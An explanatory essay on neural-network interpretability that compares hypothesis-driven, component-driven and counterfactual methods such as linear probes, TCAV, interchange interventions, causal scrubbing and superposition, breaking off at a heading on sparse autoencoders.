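# Top-down, bottom-up and counterfactual explanation of neural network behaviour

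## Three starting points for explaining a neural network

Interpretability is machine learning research that tries to explain why a trained neural network produces the outputs it does. This is difficult because nobody writes the rules the network follows. Developers write a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the network performs well on examples.

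In the top-down approach, a researcher names a concept or mechanism, then tests whether the network has it or uses it. In the bottom-up approach, a procedure decomposes the network's internals without a predefined list of concepts, and people or other models interpret the resulting parts. In the counterfactual approach, a researcher alters an input and checks whether the output changes. Supporters of these approaches disagree about whether a wrong hypothesis can pass its test, whether open-ended methods escape the researcher's assumptions, and which approach finds things nobody was looking for. These disputes are hard to follow because the field uses several of its central words in more than one sense.

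### What goes on inside two networks

An image classifier receives the pixels of a photograph and returns a score for each possible label. It can be accurate for odd reasons. For example, some image models identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). A language model receives text split into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and outputs one new token at a time. The language model discussed here is Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

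Both networks compute in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next. The list a layer computes for one input or one token is called an *activation*, written $h$, and has $n$ entries. Each entry is the output of one neuron, so the obvious plan is to work out what each neuron responds to.

Explaining a network neuron by neuron mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. Bereska and Gavves (2024) use this example in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* to explain why researchers stopped treating neurons as the natural unit. One proposed reason for such mixed responses is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by encoding them in overlapping combinations of neurons. A space with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ exactly perpendicular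 directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. A network that tolerates some interference between features can therefore store many more than $n$ of them.

Researchers therefore usually define a *feature* as a direction or unit in the network's activations that may correspond to a concept. If $v$ is a direction of length one, the dot product $h \cdot v$ measures how strongly the feature is present in an activation $h$. A *concept* is a property of inputs that a person can describe in words, such as "striped" or "contains fingers". Whether a feature in the network matches a concept in the input is an empirical question. Papers often blur this distinction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that "feature" sometimes refers to an internal component and sometimes to a property of the input,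 such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge.

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an input or an activation, made to measure its effect on the output. For example, a researcher can change the input by masking the fingers in a photograph, or change the internals by replacing an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, which moves it along a feature's direction $v$ by an amount $\alpha$. These two kinds of intervention can give different information, as an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows.

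Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised the completion from a similar sentence in its training data. Changing the input does little to distinguish these explanations. Replacing Dallas with Oakland changes the answer to Sacramento, which is equally consistent with both.

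Lindsey and colleagues left "Dallas" in the prompt and edited the activations. They suppressed a group of features they had labelled "Texas" and switched on a group labelled "California", which they had identified from the Oakland prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento". A pure lookup from Dallas to Austin has no Texas step to edit, so the result is evidence against the model using lookup alone. Lookup may still contribute, since the researchers also found a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the longer one. They selected this example from their successes, and they estimate that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

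### Who supplies the candidate, and what gets altered

The labels "top-down", "bottom-up" and "counterfactual" mix two questions: who proposes the candidate explanation (a researcher or a procedure), and what someone changes to see whether it matters (the input or the network's internals). Combining the answers gives four cells, shown here with one method in each.

| | Alter the input | Alter the internals |
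| --- | --- | --- |
| **A researcher supplies the candidate** | Minimal pair: write two inputs that differ only in the suspected property, and compare the outputs | Concept direction: find a direction for a named concept, then add it to the activations or subtract it |
| **A procedure supplies the candidate** | Counterfactual search: an algorithm looks for a small change to the input that flips the output | Sparse autoencoder: an algorithm learns features without concept labels, and a researcher suppresses one to measure its effect |

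Any of the four approaches could reveal that the fish classifier relies on hands. The first two require a researcher who already suspects this. The researcher could mask the hands and see whether the score for "fish" drops, or collect photographs with and without hands, compute the direction that separates their activations, and subtract it. Without that suspicion, the researcher could run a search that alters patches of the image until the label flips, then notice that the patches cover fingers. A sparse autoencoder might also yield a feature that responds to hands, and suppressing that feature might lower the score.

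In this layout, "top-down" is a row, since a researcher can test a named hypothesis by altering either inputs or activations. "Counterfactual" is a column, and "bottom-up" covers only the bottom right cell. A minimal pair is therefore both top-down and counterfactual, so people who contrast the two approaches are often comparing things that overlap.

The left column also shows that counterfactual inputs can be used with or without a prior hypothesis, so they don't belong to one side of the dispute over hypotheses. Sharkey and colleagues describe using them to test whether a network relies on the concept "dog", by changing the dog in an image to a cat and observing the output. Without a hypothesis, one can search for a change to the input that would have changed the output. The result is a *counterfactual explanation*, such as "without this patch, the label would not have been 'fish'". Both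 uses may alter an image in exactly the same way, and the difference is whether anyone had the fingers in mind beforehand.

Some methods don't fit neatly into one cell of the table. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen concept from activations, alters nothing by itself, so it belongs in the top right cell only when a researcher then edits what it found. A method can also draw a candidate explanation from the internals but test it by changing the input. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, investigated why early versions of the model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Their tool, a pair of language models that turn an activation into text and the text back into an activation, produced descriptions suggesting that the model represented one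 user as a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, an obvious possible cue, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This shows that the word was not necessary for the switch to Russian. It is weaker evidence for the tool's own account, because other explanations remain possible.

### Generating a hypothesis and testing one

*Hypothesis generation* means producing candidate explanations, and testing means finding out whether one of them is true. A method can be good at one and useless at the other, and many arguments about interpretability tools arise because people judge a tool meant for one job by how well it does the other.

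Sharkey and colleagues make this distinction in their account of reverse engineering, which has three steps. A researcher decomposes the network into parts, describes what each part does, and validates the descriptions. They treat the descriptions as hypotheses, however convincing they look. If one fails validation, the researcher goes back and improves either the description or the decomposition. Lindsey and colleagues also treat their attribution graphs as hypotheses. These diagrams trace how features influence one another on one prompt, but the features come from a more interpretable stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They therefore test the graphs by editing Haiku's own activations. They fixed their labels and groupings of features before measuring the effects of these edits, which kept them from renaming a feature to suit the result.

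Top-down methods can generate hypotheses as well as test those that come from bottom-up work. For example, a probe might read "contains fingers" from a classifier's activations with high accuracy. This is top-down work because the researcher supplied the concept, but the result shows only that information about fingers is available at that layer. The network may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that probing should serve only to generate hypotheses about which components have a causal link to a concept, with interventions or other methods to confirm them. A researcher who starts with a definite hypothesis about what the network represents can therefore end up with an untested one about where that information is and whether the network uses it.

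Lindsey and colleagues expect generating hypotheses to be harder than checking them, and increasingly so as models grow more capable. They argue that once someone has a hypothesis, simpler tools such as probes may be enough to check it. They present this as an expectation rather than a finding, and it matters a great deal to the case for bottom-up work. If good hypotheses were easy to find, there would be much less reason to put effort into a procedure that proposes them.

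Such a procedure is useful largely because it can find candidates that the researcher would not have proposed. Almost any result can look surprising or obvious after the fact, so we define an *unexpected property* as one that was not on the researcher's prior list of candidates. Someone studying the fish classifier might list fins, scales, body shape and blue water. Fingers would then be unexpected, even though "finger" is an ordinary concept. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), a position paper, draws a related distinction between tasks in which concepts are inputs, known beforehand, and tasks in which concepts are outputs.

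Under this definition, a listed candidate that fails its test is not an unexpected property, though the result may be surprising. For example, learning that the classifier ignores scales is a surprising answer to a question somebody had already asked. A new candidate also has to pass a test before it counts as a property of the network, because new descriptions can be wrong. The text descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained sometimes contain false claims about the input. Finally, the list has to exist beforehand. Lindsey and colleagues report that their case studies revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they call this a subjective judgement and note that they did not formally preregister their hypotheses.

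Automated probing is a borderline case. Sharkey and colleagues observe that probing can find only the concepts researchers were already looking for, and suggest that building the datasets automatically might be a way forward. If a program also chose which concepts to try, a probe could find one that wasn't on the researcher's list. The same tool would then belong one row lower in the table.

### Where the labels come from

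Interpretability took the words "top-down" and "bottom-up" from an older argument about how to study brains. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, trace that argument to the origins of cognitive neuroscience. In that field, top-down researchers first define a behaviour and break it into computations, then look for neural processes that carry them out. Bottom-up researchers first describe and manipulate neural parts, then infer what those parts are for. John Krakauer and colleagues defended the top-down approach in 2017, arguing that nobody can understand neuronal results without higher-level concepts. In 2020 the neuroscientist György Buzsáki defended the bottom-up approach, arguing that most terms for behaviour are older than neuroscience and there is little guarantee that they match distinct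 brain mechanisms. David Poeppel and Federico Adolfi reduced the dispute to a choice between asking "What is a mechanism for X?" and "What is Y a mechanism for?"

Chris Olah, who led much of the early work on circuits (groups of connected components that together carry out a computation), called that work bottom-up in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). He defines this as studying small pieces "without an a priori theory", and argues for it because networks contain so much correlated computation that a researcher with a plausible but mistaken idea will easily find support for it. A few months later, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) used the label top-down for its work on concepts such as honesty and power-seeking. By 2024 the pair of labels had become a convention. Bereska and Gavves call concept-based work top-down and mechanistic work bottom-up, and *Multilevel Interpretability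 Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses nearly the same division.

Olah and Zou's group use "top-down" and "bottom-up" in slightly different senses. Olah's contrast is about whether theory comes first, while Zou and colleagues are mainly concerned with the unit of analysis. They borrow a distinction from neuroscience between a "Sherringtonian" view, which explains cognition by connections between individual neurons, and a "Hopfieldian" view, which explains it by patterns of activity across whole populations. They favor the Hopfieldian view. A method can be bottom-up in one sense but not the other. A sparse autoencoder starts without a list of concepts, which makes it bottom-up in Olah's sense, but the features it learns are typically directions spread across many neurons. Circuit research usually begins when a person picks a task for the network to perform, a step that Sharkey and colleagues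 class as concept-based.

A method isn't necessarily bottom-up just because it uses no labelled data. Zou and colleagues use no labels by default, but their procedure prompts the model to consider the amount of a named concept in a passage, then extracts a direction from the resulting activations. The researcher has therefore already chosen a candidate concept by naming it in the prompt.

"Mechanistic interpretability" causes more trouble than either label. Olah coined the term, first using it publicly in 2020, to set circuit analysis apart from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a classification. It has since spread well beyond that purpose. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four current uses:

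- research that explains a network through causal mechanisms in its internals;
- any research that describes the internals at all;
- whatever comes out of the community that grew up around the term;
- the whole field of interpretability.

A probe on its own satisfies the second of these but not the first. Language researchers were training probes years before the term existed, and according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, people now often classify probing as mechanistic. Sharkey and colleagues include both reverse engineering and concept-based work under the same heading. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses a narrower definition, designed partly to exclude concept-based interpretability. Vilas and colleagues warn in a footnote that the name can be confusing because top-down researchers study mechanisms too. The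 word "mechanistic" in a paper's title therefore doesn't indicate whether the hypothesis came before the experiment or out of it.

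## The case for starting from a stated hypothesis

People who ask about a network often have a specific concept in mind. A hospital may want to know whether a model that grades eye scans relies on the signs of disease that doctors use. A company may want to know whether its image classifier responds to gender. Both already have a candidate explanation, so instead of searching the network for one, they need a test that can show whether it is right.

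Researchers have developed several such tests, which differ in how much they establish. A linear probe can show that information about a concept can be read from a layer. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures whether the output responds to the concept. Interchange interventions check whether a part of the network plays the role that a proposed algorithm assigns to it. Causal scrubbing estimates how much of the network's performance a complete explanation accounts for.

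### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network. To take one reading, a researcher runs labelled examples through the trained network and records the activation $h_k$ at layer $k$. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to predict the labels from those activations:

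$$f_k(h_k) = \text{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights, and the softmax function turns its scores into probabilities. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

Alain and Bengio began with the labels the network had learned to predict. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe on the raw pixels got 99% of its predictions wrong. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and fell at almost every later step, reaching 31% after the last block. A researcher can also train probes on any labels, which Alain and Bengio describe as filling in the blank in "does this part of the model contain any information about ___?" The researcher has to fill in the blank before training starts. *LPASS* (2025), which applies probes to language models that look for vulnerabilities in code, gives the number of lines in a piece of code as an example.

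A probe measures how accessible a concept is to a simple classifier. Processing an image can't add information about whether it contains a lion, so the raw pixels hold at least as much of that information as any later layer. Probes on later layers do better because the network has rearranged the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. A probe's accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. On a handwritten-digit task, Alain and Bengio found that passing the images through an untrained network with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a low error alone doesn't show that the network learned anything about the concept.

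It also doesn't show that the network uses the concept. The remaining methods try to close that gap.

### Concept activation vectors

TCAV measures how sensitive a network's output is to a concept that the user defines with example images. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), partly as an alternative to saliency maps, where the viewer has to guess what the highlighted pixels have in common. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists the simpler questions that TCAV can answer, such as whether the "glass" concept mattered to a prediction, or which of two concepts mattered more.

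Suppose the question is whether "striped" matters to a classifier's score for "zebra". The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. They don't have to come from the network's training data, and Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30 pictures per concept.
2. Record the activations that both sets produce at one layer, and train a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.
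3. For each zebra image, calculate how the zebra score changes as the activation $h$ moves a tiny step along $v$. If $g$ is the part of the network that turns $h$ into the zebra score, this is the directional derivative

$$S = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g(h + \epsilon v) - g(h)}{\epsilon} = \nabla g(h) \cdot v$$

4. Find the share of zebra images for which $S$ is positive. This is the TCAV score.

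As an invented example, take 200 zebra images. If $S$ is positive for 164 of them, the score is $164/200 = 0.82$.

That number means little by itself, because two sets of random pictures would also produce a vector with a score. That score could even be extreme, since almost any vector will score close to 0 or 1 if the gradient $\nabla g(h)$ points in roughly the same direction for every zebra image. But vectors made from random sets should score 0.5 on average, because swapping the two sets reverses the vector and turns a score of $s$ into $1 - s$, and neither order is more likely than the other.

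Kim and colleagues therefore fit the concept vector many times, typically 500, each time against new random pictures, then use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. In the invented example, "striped" would pass if the repeated scores clustered around 0.82, and fail if they scattered widely around 0.5. At one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, the test rejected "dotted" for zebras despite its high score. Among the concepts that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important for zebras.

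A TCAV score counts only the sign of each derivative, so it doesn't measure the size of an effect. A concept that raises every zebra score by a trivial amount gets the maximum TCAV score of 1.0.

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV against something close to a known answer by training four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. The captions were more reliable for some networks than for others, so a network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. If accuracy stayed high when the captions were removed, the network must have been using the picture. TCAV scores closely tracked these results. When 50 people used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

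The team also tested a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 to level 4. At level 4, the important concepts matched the ones doctors use. At level 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more severe disease, which is consistent with the model often grading level 1 cases as level 2. A doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell the model to give those aneurysms less weight at level 1. An expert could act on this result directly because the test used the expert's own terms.

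### Interchange interventions

A TCAV score shows that the output responds to a concept but gives little information about the computation in between. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) test hypotheses about that computation. They first write down an algorithm the network might be using, expressed as a causal model. They then propose which activations correspond to which of the model's variables. Finally, they swap activations between inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

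Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that it first computes $x + y$, stores the result at a location $L_1$, and then adds $z$. To test this, run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the activation at $L_1$. Then run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activation at $L_1$ with the saved one. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be $4 + 5 + 3 = 12$. Other hypotheses about $L_1$ predict other outputs:

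| What $L_1$ holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| $x$ only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The finished sum | 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

An unmodified run can't distinguish these hypotheses, since they all predict the correct sum. One swap isn't enough either, because if $L_1$ held $x + z$, the output would be $4 + 6 + 2$, which is also 12. Taking the saved activation from (4, 5, 9) instead would distinguish $x + y$, which still predicts 12, from $x + z$, which predicts 15.

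The full hypothesis therefore covers every pair of inputs. Write $C$ for the causal model, $N$ for the network and $S_1$ for the variable $x + y$. For every input $a$ and every source input $a'$, the hypothesis requires

$$C^{S_1 \leftarrow a'}(a) = N^{L_1 \leftarrow a'}(a)$$

The arrows mean "replace this with the value it takes on $a'$". With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs. If the equation holds for all of these pairs, and a matching equation holds for the location that stores $z$, then the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, which means that intervening on the algorithm's variables has the same effects as intervening on the corresponding activations.

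Geiger and colleagues then applied the method to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Their sentences combined quantifiers, negation and adjectives in complicated ways. An algorithm had generated the correct labels by comparing corresponding words, then corresponding phrases, and so on up to whole sentences. That algorithm gave the researchers a ready-made hypothesis about how a network might solve the task. BERT, a pretrained language model that they trained further on these sentences, reached 88% accuracy, compared with 46% for an LSTM, an older kind of network.

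The researchers tried swaps between all pairs of 1,000 examples, for each step of the algorithm and each candidate location. They didn't expect the equation to hold everywhere, so they looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap had the predicted effect. For almost every step, they found a sizeable group for BERT and a much smaller one for the LSTM. They conclude that BERT *partially* implements the algorithm. The explanation applies only within those groups, and the researchers had already left out examples the network got wrong.

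Geiger and colleagues also ran probes on the same network. The probes found the relation between the two sentences' object phrases at nearly every location tested, even after a correction for what a probe can learn by itself. The swaps identified only a few locations where changing that information changed the output as predicted. This is the clearest evidence here that interventions are more selective than probes. They also constructed a small network in which a probe succeeds at a location that has no effect on the output.

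Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. A network can score badly on it while getting every ordinary input right. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) works through such a case, in which the swaps refute the proposed match between algorithm and network. This result only counts against the algorithm at the locations tested, and the network could still implement it somewhere else.

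### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually test one variable at a time. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a way for researchers to test an entire explanation at once, including its claims about which parts of the network don't matter. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. Its method represents a hypothesis as three objects, $(G, I, c)$:

- $G$ is a graph of the network's actual computation, divided into whatever components are convenient.
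- $I$ is a smaller graph of the proposed explanation, in which each node computes something a person can understand.
- $c$ maps each node of $I$ to the component of $G$ that supposedly does that job.

Suppose a network takes three numbers. The hypothesis is that component $A$ checks whether the first number exceeds 3, component $B$ checks whether the second does, and component $D$ uses their results to check whether either condition holds. It also says that the third number and component $C$ don't matter. The first number exceeds 3 in both of the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so the hypothesis implies that $A$'s activation on one can replace its activation on the other without harm. It doesn't allow the same swap for $B$, since 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not. It allows $C$ to take its activation from any input.

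Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows. It works backwards from the output. For each component that the hypothesis gives a meaning, it picks a random input that agrees with the original input on that meaning. For the other components, it picks any random input. It then does the same for the components that feed into each of these, so a single run can combine activations from dozens of inputs. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should perform as well as before.

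Redwood Research resamples activations instead of using the common alternative of setting them to zero. Zeroing a component can break the network simply because later layers never receive zeros in normal use. Resampling replaces the activation with a normal value that doesn't depend on the current input, which better matches the claim that the component carries no relevant information.

The team first tried the method on a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that checks whether brackets balance. They had already worked out an explanation by less systematic means, in which three attention heads, components that move information between tokens, pass the important results to the output. Two of them check that the sequence opens with "(" and has as many opening as closing brackets, and the third checks the nesting depth. The explanation also specified where these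 heads get their information. On a scale where 100% is the original network's performance and 0% is its performance against shuffled labels, the complete explanation recovered 72%, while versions that left out some of the detail recovered 84% and 88%. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, so it has more opportunities to fail.

They also tested induction heads, which help a language model continue a repeated pattern. If "B" followed "A" earlier in the text, the model predicts "B" after the next "A". A simple account of how these heads work recovered only 35% of performance. The team revised it in several ways, for example by letting the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and reached 86%. They made those changes in response to earlier scores, so 86% is weaker evidence than it would be if they had fixed the hypothesis in advance.

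Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of causal scrubbing, later said its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon interpretability work a few months afterwards. Shlegeris suspects that few people adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that a published explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic held up quite well under causal scrubbing.

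### How a theory of the task guides the search

Testing a hypothesis about a mechanism requires knowing which parts of the network to examine. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, a summary of the causal abstraction work, calls the number of possible matches between an algorithm and a large network astronomical. Geiger and colleagues used the algorithm to make their search manageable. For the step that compares two object phrases, they examined the activations above the words in those phrases and above two special tokens that BERT adds to its input.

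A general argument for starting from a hypothesis comes from the neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who argued in 1976 that explaining a complex system requires several levels of description. One level covers what the system computes and why, another the algorithm, and another the physical parts that carry it out. Vilas and colleagues apply this to neural networks and argue that the upper levels guide research on the lower ones. In their example, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved in processing speech, but they understood what each part did much better once someone had proposed the computational steps that speech requires.

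Vilas and colleagues apply the same idea to factual recall in language models. At the top level, the task is to complete a triple by returning the attribute (Paris) for a given subject (France) and relation (capital). One candidate algorithm boosts everything associated with France and everything associated with capitals, combines the two and picks the strongest result. If the model uses this algorithm, certain weights should respond strongly to the tokens that name the subject, and the weights paired with them should promote that subject's attributes.

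Vilas and colleagues warn against the alternative, which is to find a component that affects the behaviour and treat its location as the explanation. Researchers had located layers that appeared to carry factual information in a language model, but later work found that this didn't reliably show where to edit a fact. Vilas and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step theory might have described those layers more accurately. That is speculation, though the speech example gives it some support.

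Marr's argument supports having a theory of the task, but it doesn't show that research must begin with one. For example, we can know that the addition network computes $x + y + z$ without knowing which pair it adds first. Researchers who start from a theory may also look in the wrong place if the network solves the task in an unexpected way, such as by using the background of a photograph to tell animals from objects. Vilas and colleagues themselves recommend combining the two directions, using findings about components to revise the theory and vice versa.

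### Claims that can fail

Supporters of top-down work think its main advantage is that it answers the questions people have. Stanford AI Lab points out that a network is fully visible and deterministic, so in one sense anyone can explain its behaviour by listing the arithmetic. That list doesn't show whether the model treats groups fairly or is safe to deploy. A hypothesis stated in terms of gender or disease bears on those questions, and an intervention can connect it to what the network computes.

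Stating the hypothesis first also makes its assumptions easier to criticise. Vilas and colleagues argue that all interpretability research makes assumptions, and that people can examine the explicit ones. Someone who doubts a TCAV result can look at the pictures that defined "striped", and someone who doubts a causal scrubbing result can inspect the graph. But a researcher can state a hypothesis clearly and still leave out the conditions under which the experiment supports it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) audits ten papers for this omission, including work on probing, causal abstraction and sparse autoencoders, and argues for disclosing these conditions across the field.

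A prior hypothesis is most useful when the researcher has also decided what would count against it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting numerical pass marks before the analysis, so that researchers can't quietly weaken a claim that misses its mark. It credits this practice with three of its most useful results. One was that attribution patching, a fast way to estimate the effect of swapping activations, gave estimates opposite to the measured effects late in training.

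Vilas and colleagues ask for what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a severe test, one that a wrong hypothesis would probably fail. They suggest comparing against untrained networks and trying the method on systems whose design is already known. The caption experiment comes close to this. Without such checks, a wrong hypothesis can sometimes pass.

Stated hypotheses also suit statistical testing, because there is a definite claim to reject. TCAV's t-test is a simple example. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* developed formal tests for claims that a particular circuit is responsible for a behaviour, and applied them to six published circuits. The tests check how well the circuit preserves the behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains unnecessary parts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) addresses "anytime-valid" evaluation of causal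 claims, in which the error guarantees hold even if a researcher looks at the results as they arrive and stops early.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, say that interpretability claims should be falsifiable (a targeted test could show them to be wrong), reproducible (the same mechanism appears across runs and small changes) and predictive (they specify in advance what will happen under new conditions).

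In their main example, a translation model turns "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. One neuron seems responsible. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or "male", which would not. Both readings fit that data, but they make different predictions about a female doctor or a male nurse, so a researcher has to test such sentences before deciding what to fix.

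Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and prediction, and find that none meets all three standards. They rate probing as reproducible, but only "maybe" falsifiable and "maybe" predictive. Sparse autoencoders also get a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction, but fail on reproducibility. Concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts chosen by experts and base their output on those predictions, are the only family to get a clear yes for falsifiability, but they fail on prediction. These ratings are judgements in a position paper rather than measurements. They modestly favour top-down methods, but also imply that naming a concept first isn't enough to make a claim rigorous.

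### Concepts nobody named

The people who developed these methods accept that they can test only the hypotheses someone has thought of. Kim and colleagues write that an interpretation will unavoidably miss some human concepts, and they leave the automatic discovery of concepts to future work. Stanford AI Lab concedes that researchers can miss real structure if they test the wrong matches between algorithm and network. It uses probes and other quick methods to choose promising locations to test.

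The work needed to test each concept shortens the list further. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) note in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that TCAV takes considerable human effort, because someone has to assemble a set of images for each concept. A later method, Automatic Concept Extraction, avoids this by cutting up images of a class and grouping the pieces that produce similar activations. It then uses TCAV to rank the groups by importance, so the scoring stays the same but the concepts are proposed automatically.

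Causal scrubbing is a partial exception. It treats every component not included in the hypothesis as irrelevant, so leaving out an important one will usually lower the score. The full bracket explanation failed to recover 28% of the network's performance, so Redwood Research concluded that the explanation had missed a pathway or misdescribed a feature. The team would have needed another hypothesis to find out which.

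## The case for starting from the network's own components

The argument for bottom-up work begins with a doubt about how far people can trust their own hypotheses about a network.

### How a plausible guess finds support

Olah admits that starting with features and circuits is a strange choice, since the questions people care about usually concern the whole model. He starts there because, in his experience, correlated computation can easily produce "illusory supporting evidence" for a mistaken idea.

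His example is a network that classifies photographs. Someone might guess that it contains a dog-head detector, and such networks do seem to have one. But the layers just before it detect only the parts of a dog's head, such as the snout, fur and eyes. A linear probe on one of those earlier layers will still indicate a dog-head detector.

Suppose each of the three part detectors outputs 1 when its part is in the picture and 0 otherwise. A probe can add up the outputs and predict "dog head" whenever the total is above 2.5. It will be very accurate, since few pictures contain all three parts without a dog's head. But the probe combined the outputs itself. Nothing in that layer responds to dog heads as such, and the network only puts the parts together later.

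Editing the activations might not expose the mistake either. Moving an activation along the probe's direction strengthens snout, fur and eyes together, so the later dog-head detector would respond just as the mistaken hypothesis predicts. The mistake matters to someone who wants to know how the network recognises dogs, though not to someone who only wants to know whether the layer carries enough information to recognise them.

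Olah's alternative is to study parts small enough to check thoroughly. He argues that for a small enough circuit, a statement about its behaviour becomes a question of mathematical reasoning. Such statements cover very little of what the model does, but he hopes that researchers can eventually build larger claims out of them. He compares this approach to the foundations of mathematics, which mathematicians rarely use day to day but can fall back on when they need to check something. His essay is an informal note and doesn't measure how often top-down searches go wrong. The dog-head example shows that the problem is possible, but the claim that it is common is based on his group's experience.

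### Superposition

This plan requires parts that make sense individually, and neurons often don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition would explain this, because a network that stores features in overlapping directions has to use the same neurons for different features.

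Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that superposition can arise in very small networks. Their networks receive a list of features $x$, squeeze it into a shorter list $h$, and try to recover the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that stores one feature. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a learned offset. In one case, the network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were usually zero, it stored more than two by letting their directions overlap.

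We can use idealised numbers to see why this helps. Suppose five features, A to E, have directions spaced 72° apart around a circle. If only A is on, with a value of 1, reading along each direction gives 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. Adding an offset of −0.31 and then applying ReLU sets every reading except A's to zero. The table shows what the network recovers for this input and two others.

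| Features switched on | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network handles A alone and A with B reasonably well. When A and C are on together, it loses both and wrongly recovers B. If each feature is on for 1% of inputs, independently of the others, this error happens once in 10,000 inputs. That is rare enough to be tolerable, given that the network can store three extra features. If the features were on half the time, errors like this would be common.

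The toy network needs ReLU to store more features than it has dimensions; a version without ReLU never did so. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks, so superposition in large models remains a hypothesis that fits the evidence about mixed neurons.

Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training networks without superposition. They forced very few neurons to be active at once, but the neurons still responded to mixtures of features. They explain why with a network that has a single on-off neuron and must predict which of four equally common tokens, A, B, C or D, comes next. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A perfectly but can't distinguish the other three tokens, so its average loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always narrows the next token to two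 equally likely options. This lowers the loss to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the mixed neuron. The team decided to leave the network as it was and separate its features afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

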